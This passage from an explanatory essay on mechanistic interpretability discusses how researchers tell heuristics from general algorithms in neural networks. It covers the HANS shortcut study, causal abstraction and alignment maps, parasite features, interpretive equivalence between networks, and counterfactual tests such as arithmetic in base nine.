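where *h*, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are functions of a single number. For (*a* + *b*)², *h* squares the sum. The formula *ab* + *a* + *b* also qualifies, because it equals (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) − 1 and logarithms turn the product into a sum. There is no obvious way to rewrite *a*² + *ab* + *b*² like this. The paper's experiments support the proposal, but nobody has proved it. Whether a task has a known algorithm therefore depends partly on how much work people have put into it, and that can change while the trained network stays the same.

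A marker can check the answer to an olympiad mathematics problem, but there are many valid ways to reach it. One pupil might add the numbers from 1 to 100 in order, while another pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on to get 50 × 101 = 5,050. A model whose working matches neither may be using a third valid method. The domain also has no clear boundary, because problem setters try to invent new kinds of problem.

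Researchers can also have a fixed list of inputs without one right output for each. In entailment tasks, a model labels whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 answers by Llama 3.1 405B that counted as mistakes on MNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs. All 40 pairs were open to interpretation to some degree. For one pair, 31 of 100 people chose the same label as the model. For another, the model's label matched the one most of the 100 people chose but not the official one.

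| Task | One right output per input? | Stated domain? | Known procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes | Yes | Yes, several |
| Some modular polynomials | Yes | Yes | Not for the trained networks |
| Olympiad problems | Usually | No | Many valid methods |
| Subject–verb agreement | For the form of the verb | In simple sentences | Rules of grammar |
| Entailment | In clear cases | In specially built test sets | Logic, after translation |
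| Summarizing, advising, describing oneself | Rarely | No | No |

Self-description is an unusual open-ended task because there is often a correct answer. Anthropic's researchers could tell that Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong only because they had already looked at how the model did it. Researchers can't use a correct answer to discover the mechanism if they have to know the mechanism to get that answer.

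### Three heuristics for entailment

The best-known evidence of heuristics in language models comes from entailment, a task where rules settle some of the answers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI judged entailment by three heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, those words must form an unbroken stretch of the premise, and under the constituent heuristic, that stretch must also be a complete grammatical unit.

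| Rule | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

When one of these rules applies to a pair in MNLI's training data, it gives the right label 89 to 95 per cent of the time, so training does little to make a model learn anything better. The rules are still heuristics, because anyone who knows English can see that they fail on the pairs in the last column.

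The team built a test set called HANS, with 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates. The rules give the right answer in half of the examples and the wrong one in the rest. Four models that did well on MNLI almost always answered "entailment" on HANS. They were nearly perfect where the rules work, but where they fail, the models' accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent, while guessing would give 50. One of the four was BERT, a transformer then among the best models for this task.

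McCoy and colleagues concluded only that the models behaved as if they used the rules. Their results suggest that BERT, at least, did something more complicated. It correctly rejected 39 per cent of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists", but none of the pairs that swapped subject and object. The overlap rule accepts both kinds, so it can't explain the difference.

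Paid online workers found HANS difficult too, getting 76 per cent right even after the team excluded those who failed simple control questions. Three linguists got 97 per cent. But the workers did about equally well on both halves, which suggests that they weren't relying on the three rules.

The team then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, and most of the models learned to do well on the test. To check whether the models had merely memorized the templates, the team repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT handled some of the omitted kinds of sentence correctly. But when the training data included passive sentences only in pairs without entailment, BERT rejected every passive pair with entailment, apparently because it had replaced one rough rule with another.

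The study could identify errors so clearly because the team wrote sentences for which grammar and word meaning determine the answer. Even then, it was often unclear whether a hypothesis contradicted the premise or was merely unsupported by it, so the team merged those two labels.

Later models vary widely on HANS. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat 13B on examples where the rules fail. GPT-4 got 100 per cent right for lexical overlap, 73.5 for subsequence and 80 for constituent, while Llama got 42.2, 6 and 0.8. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its constituent score to 94 but lowered its subsequence score to 61.3. The original problem persists in models fine-tuned on entailment data, which answered "entailment" for 94.7 per cent of HANS in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025).

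For recent models, the best evidence comes from sentences they can't have seen in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gave eight language models 148 new sentence pairs written to avoid well-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. The models got 93 to 98 per cent right. The team also wrote 168 new pairs in the style of MNLI and deleted all the nouns from both sets. Every model kept more of its above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50 to 75 per cent) than on the others (37 to 57 per cent), presumably because words like "not" remained. The sets are small, and in most cases only one person checked each label. Still, the results suggest that these models use shortcuts when available but can also manage without them, so finding a shortcut doesn't show that a model has no better method.

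### Does predicting text supply the right answer?

One reply is that language models do have a reference function, because their training sets them a precise task. Let *p*(*x* | *c*) be the probability that token *x* comes next in real text after the context *c*, and let *q*(*x* | *c*) be the probability the model gives it. The model's average loss for that context is

−Σ *p*(*x* | *c*) log *q*(*x* | *c*) = −Σ *p*(*x* | *c*) log *p*(*x* | *c*) + Σ *p*(*x* | *c*) log [*p*(*x* | *c*) / *q*(*x* | *c*)],

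where each sum runs over all tokens. The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The second is zero when the model's probabilities match those of the text and positive otherwise. So there is one ideal output for every context, although it is a list of probabilities and not a single word.

Nobody knows *p*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible contexts of ten tokens. Most longer passages occur once or never, and seeing one continuation gives very little information about the probabilities of the others. Researchers therefore don't know the first term either, and can't tell from a model's loss how close the model is to the ideal. They would also have to decide what counts as real text, which is the domain problem again. The training data is a definite collection, but a model that matched it exactly would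 have memorized it and would have no guidance for new sentences.

Even a model that matched text perfectly could be wrong. If a third of the texts that named Australia's capital said Sydney, the model would give Sydney a probability of one third, although the capital is Canberra. MNLI has a bias of this kind. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and it got 54.3 per cent right, where guessing would give 33. The people who wrote the hypotheses had tended to use words like "not" and "never" in contradictions. In MNLI, a hypothesis containing "not" is therefore more likely to be a contradiction, and a model that aims to match the data should use that fact. Using it to judge entailment is a heuristic, because whether two sentences contradict each other depends on both. The same neuron could count as part of a correct computation if the reference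 function is the distribution of the data, and as a heuristic if the reference function is entailment.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by studying sequences that follow known rules. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Several moves may be legal at once, but the rules determine exactly which, whereas ordinary text has no rules that specify all the acceptable next words. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's internal values with near-perfect accuracy. When they altered those values to change a square, the network produced moves that fitted the altered board.

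### How far do grammar and logic reach?

Grammar supplies rules for part of the task. After "The managers near the scientist", the verb should be "resign" and not "resigns", because it agrees with "managers". But "dance" and "complain" would also be grammatical, and grammar doesn't determine which of these verbs to choose.

A model can also follow a rule of grammar without using the same information elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues note that BERT failed every subject–object swap in HANS, although it had done well on an earlier test of subject–verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) located attention heads in a small model, Gemma 3 1B, that help link a word to its grammatical position in the sentence, such as "book" to the position after "read" in "the book that she read". Making these heads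 50 per cent stronger raised the model's HANS score only from 52.3 to 54.9 per cent.

Formal semantics translates sentences into logic, so a theorem prover can check mechanically whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) had five language models translate whole problems into formulas and passed them to a prover. This gave the right label for 97.2 per cent of problems in ProofWriter, a relatively easy set, and 77.5 per cent in FOLIO, which experts wrote in more varied language. A single mistranslated clause can make a whole problem fail. When the models instead proposed a proof in ordinary language and the prover checked it step by step, accuracy on FOLIO rose to 88.4 per cent.

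The prover can check only the formulas it receives. If a language model writes them, the reference depends on the same kind of system it is meant to judge. Canoğlu and Qara also left out general entailment collections like MNLI, because the sentences in them lack the explicit logical structure the method needs. This limits formal semantics to a fairly small part of what people write.

Even where logic applies, someone has to decide whether to grade answers by logical validity. "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored the same answers from a group of models for both validity and believability. The models got 81.7 per cent right by validity and 56.2 per cent by believability. A mechanism that responds to plausibility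 would be a heuristic if the standard is validity, but might be exactly what is needed if the standard is believability.

Where people disagree, researchers could use the distribution of human answers as the reference. Madaan and colleagues compared models' probabilities with the labels that 100 people gave to each pair of sentences. Larger models came closer to the human distribution, but they were much further from it than two groups of people were from each other. This comparison gives researchers a definite measure of agreement with people, but a majority can be wrong about what follows from a sentence.

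### Do the findings about arithmetic carry over?

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models normally solve a problem with several different mechanisms at once, as they do in arithmetic. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. In Othello-GPT, preliminary work found many local rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to a particular square. For arguments like the one about the trout, they cite studies that found a circuit for logical form, but its effect was often weaker than that of mechanisms responding to the content.

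Their tentative explanation is that a transformer has many attention heads and neurons working in parallel, and training doesn't push it towards a single elegant rule if a thousand rough ones are good enough. People look for a few simple principles because they can't keep a thousand rules in mind, a limitation the network doesn't have. Williams and colleagues similarly describe a model's answer as often coming from many small, interconnected routines that have proved useful across tasks.

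Beckmann and Queloz describe general procedures in language models as well as heuristics. One example is the induction head, an attention head that works with an earlier one to continue repeated patterns. If "Michael" was followed by "Jordan" earlier in a text, the induction head raises the logit of "Jordan" when "Michael" appears again. It works just as well on sequences of random tokens, so it is close to a general algorithm for repeating a sequence. It is still a heuristic for predicting text, because the next word after "Michael" may be "Jackson" this time.

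Their idea of parallel mechanisms is very broad. They treat the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network as an early glimpse of it, but those frequencies are terms of one formula for modular addition. If even that network counts, finding parallel mechanisms in language would not be surprising. Whether the mechanisms together perform a general computation is a separate question, which researchers could address for arithmetic only because they knew the right answers.

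Furuta and colleagues are more cautious about generalizing, even from one modular arithmetic operation to another. They reused parts of networks trained on one operation in new networks for another. Parts from addition helped with simple formulas such as 2*a* + *b* but often interfered with more complicated ones. This is a reason not to assume that language models work like networks trained on addition just because both are transformers. It doesn't show that the arithmetic networks use unrelated algorithms, since two networks can store the same algorithm differently.

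The training data may be a better guide than the kind of task to whether a model learns a heuristic. The most obvious shortcuts fail on modular addition, but in MNLI the overlap rule is right about nine times in ten when it applies. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures on HANS largely to the training data. Their retraining experiment supports this, because BERT improved greatly with new examples and no change to its design. On this view, heuristics are most likely in language where a simple rule is nearly always right in the training text, and we can't learn how common that is from studies of arithmetic.

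## Can causal abstraction replace the known algorithm?

Researchers can use causal abstraction without knowing a correct algorithm, because the method tests any algorithm they propose. They intervene on the network, make the matching intervention on the proposed algorithm, and check whether both give the same output. The proposal can be a rough rule. For example, someone who suspects that a model judges entailment by word overlap can test that rule, because it predicts an output for every intervention, even when that output is the wrong entailment judgment. The method ranks the proposals researchers have thought of, and a heuristic may rank highest.

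### One swap, made twice

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a tiny network that computes logical AND. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8 is positive. That happens only when both inputs are 1, so the network is always right.

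The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks whether both are true. A natural guess is that *h*₁ holds the first variable and *h*₂ the second. To test this with an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, then repeats the base run with one value copied from the source run. This is activation patching, except that the experimenter also makes the same swap in the algorithm to get a prediction to compare with the network's result.

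Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the algorithm, the swap changes the first variable from false to true while the second stays true, so the answer should become "true". In the network, *h*₁ is 0.60 in the source run and *h*₂ is 0.94 in the base run. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "false". The algorithm's prediction is wrong here, even though the network answers every ordinary input correctly.

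The guess about where the variables are was wrong because the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes the two. Rotating (*h*₁, *h*₂) back by 20 degrees gives two values, *y*₁ and *y*₂, that equal the original inputs. The experimenter can copy *y*₁ from source to base, which gives (1, 1), and rotate the result forward by 20 degrees to get *h*₁ = 0.60 and *h*₂ = 1.28. The total is 0.08, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

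The rotation is an alignment map, a function that translates a network's internal state into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. With the rotation, swapping the first variable gives the predicted output for all 16 pairs of base and source. Without it, 15 pairs give the predicted output, so a wrong alignment still has an IIA of 94 per cent. A network that always answered "false" would score 75 per cent, so an IIA means little without a baseline.

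Nobody can guess the right rotation in a large network, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains one. It keeps the network's weights fixed, makes many swaps, and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. They tested it on a network that had learned to detect whether two pairs of items match, meaning that each pair contains two identical items or each contains two different ones. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100 per cent for an algorithm that first compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results.

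A second experiment also reached 100 per cent, but for a different reason. The team fine-tuned a language model on premises and hypotheses that differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The proposed algorithm had one variable, for whether the first word entails the second. The team could then split the representation DAS had found into one for each word. At that point in the model, it had stored which two words were present, but not how they were related. A later part of the model could get the relation from a general ordering of categories or from a list of memorized pairs, and the perfect score doesn't distinguish between them.

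### Which account of comparing quantities fits best?

Sasaki and colleagues used this approach to rank explanations of how language models choose the larger of two quantities. They studied seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Most of the figures below are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. The model was always right when one length was 10 to 100 times the other. When the ratio was below about 1.6, accuracy fell to 75–79 per cent.

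The team first looked for a simple formula that predicts how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. They tried formulas that used different information about the two quantities, fitting each to 20,000 comparisons and testing it on 5,000 others. R-squared is the share of the variation in the model's preference that a formula explains. The exact margin is the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers plus the difference between the logarithms of their unit sizes, and its sign gives the correct answer.

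| Information in the formula | R², all comparisons | R², close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Rough sizes of the number and unit differences | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Precise number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both lengths converted to a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The best predictor for close comparisons uses only which number is larger and which unit is larger. When the units differ in a close comparison, these two cues conflict, but they still predict the model's preference, so its errors follow a pattern. Formulas that replaced the number difference with a cruder cue, either the first digits or the number of digits, did much worse, reaching at most 0.186.

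The figure of 0.022 makes the exact margin look worse than it is. The formulas in the table are linear, and the margin hardly varies among close comparisons, so a line fitted to the whole range predicts nearly the same preference for all of them. A model could use the exact margin and still fit this line badly if its preference rose steeply around zero and then levelled off. When the team fitted S-shaped curves instead, the exact margin scored slightly higher than the number and unit differences across all comparisons (0.827 against 0.816), but still much lower on close ones (0.091 against 0.731).

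A third test used a small neural network as the formula. For close comparisons, a network given the exact margin scored 0.356, and one given the two differences scored 0.736. The margin is the sum of the two differences, so the second network had at least as much information as the first. Its much better score shows that the model's preference depends on something besides the margin. But some of the cues' success may come from pairs with the same unit, where choosing the larger number is correct.

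The rough cues also work better for some comparisons than for others. When Sasaki and colleagues mixed metric and imperial lengths, knowing which number and unit were larger predicted preferences less well than the exact margin did (0.703 versus 0.777). For close comparisons, neither did better than always predicting the average preference. The rough sizes of the differences still predicted those preferences to some extent, with an R-squared of 0.303.

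The team then used DAS to compare four sets of intermediate variables:

- the number difference and the unit difference
- the number difference and the sizes of the two units
- the two lengths on a common scale
- the two numbers and the two unit sizes, all separate

Suppose the base question is whether 4 m or 7 cm is larger. To test the first set, the experimenter might take the number difference from "300 cm or 2 m" and the unit difference from "5 cm or 3 km". In base-10 logarithms, these are 2.18 and −5, so the total is −2.82. If the model uses the proposed algorithm, it will now choose the second option, 7 cm.

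Averaged over three layers, IIA was 0.891 for the number and unit differences and 0.805, 0.808 and 0.777 for the other sets, in the order listed. All sets used the same base questions and target answers, and chance was 0.5. IIA fell to about chance when the team swapped the roles of the two sources or replaced the trained rotation with a random one.

However, none of the four proposed algorithms was a heuristic. Each combines precise values and gives the right answer when there is no intervention. The interventions therefore support the view that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units, but they don't show that these comparisons are rough. The evidence for that comes from the fitted formulas. A direct test would propose an algorithm that keeps only the signs of the two differences and check whether it predicts the model's answers after a swap, including the wrong ones.

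The ranking also depends on which accounts the team thought to include, and it applies only to models that answer without writing out their working. When the team let a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B write out its working, it often converted the units explicitly, for example turning 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible function as an alignment map, they can align any network with any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

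1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. Texts of finite length do.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different internal states.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since every input produces a different state, a sufficiently complicated map can itself identify the input from the state, run the proposed algorithm on it, and label the state with the values of the algorithm's variables. A swap then produces a new combination of labels. The map can translate this combination into a state that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

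This would make the ranking useless for separating heuristics from general algorithms. Suppose a network subtracts correctly on some domain where column subtraction, counting up and a complete set of remainder rules also give the right answers. With unrestricted maps, all three would fit the network perfectly.

Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to act as such maps, because the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find one. On the pair-matching task, the maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights. On the task of picking the right name to complete a sentence, they reached 100 per cent on untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These untrained models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can.

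The largest of these models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. This seems to favour linear maps, though the team could not give a formal reason. Even with linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

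Flexible maps did not fit everything in practice. In the pair-matching experiments, one proposed algorithm copied the first item and did the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the most flexible maps were too small. In the name task, IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data.

### Thousands of explanations for four inputs

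Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm will fit the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The network was small enough for the team to search it exhaustively for explanations.

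They first looked for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation on the neurons before it. On average, a circuit had about 536 readings consistent with its activations, or roughly 45,500 explanations in total. The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

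Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The team could not exhaustively search a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

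These totals overstate the disagreement, since they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Every explanation of the XOR network gives the right answer for all four inputs, so we would conclude that the network computes XOR on its whole domain whichever one we choose. Language is different because nobody can test every input. Two explanations could fit equally well on the sentences in an experiment and differ on all the others, one describing a general rule and the other a shortcut.

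Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. If an explanation only has to predict and control a network, several can be useful at once. If there has to be one true explanation, current criteria don't identify it. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify it either, because many of the explanations they found were about equally simple.

### A feature that the map put together

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how even linear maps can make a model appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. In its thought experiment, a language model correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The researchers add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron isn't connected to anything later in the model, so the outputs don't change. The question is whether an alignment map could make it look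 as if the subject's gender determines the verb.

Some invented numbers show how it could. Suppose the extra neuron is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Another direction in the model's state controls the verb, and −0.5 gives "is" while +0.5 gives "are". Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Now suppose the map treats the diagonal halfway between the two directions as a single variable. Copying that variable from "the woman" to "the man" changes the state by (1, 1), to (0, 0.5), and the model outputs "are". The intervention works even though the model never uses the extra neuron, because the map has combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

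They prove that this is always possible with an invertible linear map when the inputs fall into two tight enough groups. Suppose each swap pushes the base state along the steering direction by *k* times the difference between source and base along the sorting direction. The groups lie at least 2*d* apart along the sorting direction, and inputs within a group differ by at most *s*. Along the steering direction, no input is further than *m* from zero, the output changes at a distance *t* on either side of zero, and every input is at least *g* from those thresholds. A swap between groups has to change the output even in the worst case, which requires 2*dk* > *m* + *t*. A swap within a group must leave it alone, which requires *sk* < *g*. A suitable *k* exists when

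*g*/*s* > (*m* + *t*)/(2*d*).

This is the theorem's main condition, and it does not depend on whether the model ever connects the two directions. The paper proves a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

The team then found parasite features in ordinary models. In Pythia-1b, they trained maps for the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Rotations alone had some effect. Maps that also applied an arbitrary invertible linear change to only two of the rotated values had a strong effect in many layers.

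In the second case, the proposed algorithm for two-digit addition has a variable that records whether to carry a one. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is", this variable is on. Copying its value from "The sum of 18 and 11 is", where it is off, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, but earlier work with rotations had failed to find the variable. The more flexible map appeared to find it, which could easily have fooled a researcher.

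To see what they had found with the map, the team moved the model's state to many points in the plane of the two adjusted values and recorded the output at each. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, and the answer went up or down by ten along the other. The team made the same plot for a genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural in normal verb agreement. In that plot, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

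Deleting the whole plane lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model barely needs it for addition. The team acknowledges that backup parts could have compensated for the deletion. But the team could also train a map that used the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible procedure for addition would do. The experiments by Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama adds with waves, but a researcher who had looked only at the success of the swaps could have concluded that it carries the one as children do at school.

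### What else should a match have to show?

Researchers can respond by restricting the maps. One argument for allowing only linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly. However, some small recurrent networks store sequences in a form that no linear map can separate, so researchers who use only linear maps could miss a real variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map.

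*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives a more precise, mathematical reason for caution about maps that mix variables. It considers a network in which each concept already has its own block of internal values, and shows that only reversible changes within a block and reorderings of the values always preserve the match with the concepts. For example, if the first of two binary values is replaced with the XOR of both, setting the original first value to 0 means copying the second value into the first, so the intervention is no longer the same for every input. This result limits how researchers can redescribe an alignment, but it doesn't tell them which blocks to start with.

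Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues but deny that it makes causal abstraction pointless. They describe a circuit that decides whether two pairs match, meaning that both pairs contain identical items or neither does. The circuit checks whether the items in the first pair are the same, and separately computes the final answer from all four items at once. It never compares the items in the second pair, but its two values together determine whether those items are the same. For example, if the items in the first pair are the same and the answer is "yes", the items in the second pair must be the same too. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore appears to compare the items within each pair and then compare the results.

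On their view, the circuit does implement that algorithm in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can use the map to control it. That doesn't make the algorithm a good explanation. Suppose a child has learned to match pairs of shapes and faces. If the child first compares the items in each pair, we can predict success with up and down arrows as soon as the child can tell the arrows apart. We can't make that kind of prediction about the odd circuit, because nothing in it compares the second pair. They argue that an explanation is useful when it also holds for inputs that nobody used to find it, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that.

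This reply deals well with the flexible maps that failed on new names, but less well with parasite features, because the parasitic maps passed tests on inputs outside their training data. A direction that sorts subjects by gender will sort new subjects too, and the map will still connect it to the verb. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether the model uses the connection when nobody intervenes, as the team did for addition by deleting the plane.

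The results of Sasaki and colleagues look fairly solid by these standards, but not complete. The researchers used rotations, tested the maps on new comparisons and found the same ranking in every model and unit system they tried. Their control with random rotations shows that training the map mattered, but not how well a trained map would do on a model with random weights. A high IIA also doesn't show that the model normally uses the number and unit differences. The fitted formulas help here because they describe the model's ordinary preferences without any intervention.

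### Comparing networks without describing them

All of these methods need someone to propose an algorithm, which is hardest to do in open-ended language. Sun and Toneva avoid this by asking only whether two networks work the same way, which they call interpretive equivalence. Their procedure creates variants of each network by changing parts that were irrelevant to the task in earlier experiments. If the two networks share an explanation, their variants should be hard to tell apart.

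In each round, the procedure takes two variants of one network and one of the other, and checks whether the two from the same network have more similar internal states. It then does the same with the networks' roles reversed. If *s* is the number of times the answer is yes in *n* rounds, the score is

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

With 100 rounds, there are 200 checks. The score is 0 if the answer is yes in all 200 checks, and 1 if it is yes in 100 of them, as we would expect when the variants are indistinguishable.

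Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. They made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other, and sorting algorithms scored 0.01 against counting algorithms. The method therefore detected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

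It also gave sensible results on pretrained models. Earlier studies of how models pick the right name in a sentence had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. On this task, the average score was 0.13 between the two families, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this holds more widely, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one when the score between them is high. They would still need to find the relevant parts of both models first, to know which parts they can safely change.

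Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it names parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens, about the same for articles and prepositions, and noticeably higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. They had expected the higher scores because predicting those tokens seems to depend mostly on grammar.

They also suspect that a model can predict a closing bracket just by looking for an earlier opening one. Two networks could get a high score if both relied on this shortcut, or if both kept an exact count of open brackets. To learn which method a language model uses, a researcher could compare it with a network whose method is already known, but would first have to find or build that network.

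## Can performance on altered inputs separate heuristics from general computation?

On most text, a model that predicts a closing bracket whenever the text contains an earlier opening one behaves like a model that counts brackets. They differ after a phrase such as "the dog (a terrier) barked", where the first model still predicts another closing bracket. Researchers who suspect a shortcut can therefore look for inputs where the shortcut and the general method give different answers. A model shows counterfactual generalization if it still answers correctly on inputs altered to break familiar patterns.

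Altered inputs can also distinguish between explanations that fit existing experiments equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model whose mechanism might respond to a person's gender directly or use their profession as a stand-in. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the experiments, and they differ only in what they predict for unfamiliar inputs.

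After an input is altered, a behavioural test checks whether the model's answer is still right, while a mechanistic test checks whether the same internal mechanism still produces it. The results can differ because a model may switch to another mechanism and still be right, or keep using the same one on a problem it doesn't fit.

### 27 + 62 in base nine

In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89. Base nine has no digit 9, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. Column addition still works, but we carry at nine instead of ten. In the ones column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. To check this, we can convert to base ten, where the two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written 100 in base nine.

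A stored table of base-ten sums would give 89, which isn't a base-nine number. A rule that numbers ending in 7 and 2 have a sum ending in 9 would fail too. But the test needs a sum whose answer differs between the two bases. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both, so it can't expose either mechanism.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 pairs of tasks on this idea. The two tasks in each pair require the same general procedure but differ in a condition, such as the number base or the starting positions of chess pieces. They also used simpler questions to check that the models understood the new condition. For arithmetic, the models had to name the next whole number. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had the following percentage scores on two-digit addition.

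| Base | Next number | Sum, no request for steps | Sum, step by step | Step by step, after 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually give the next number in base 9, so misunderstanding the notation explains only a small part of its failures. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11, which suggests that practice with a base mattered more than its closeness to 10. In chess, swapping the starting positions of knights and bishops reduced GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal from 87.8 to 53.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some transferable ability but also relied on procedures tied to the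 usual conditions.

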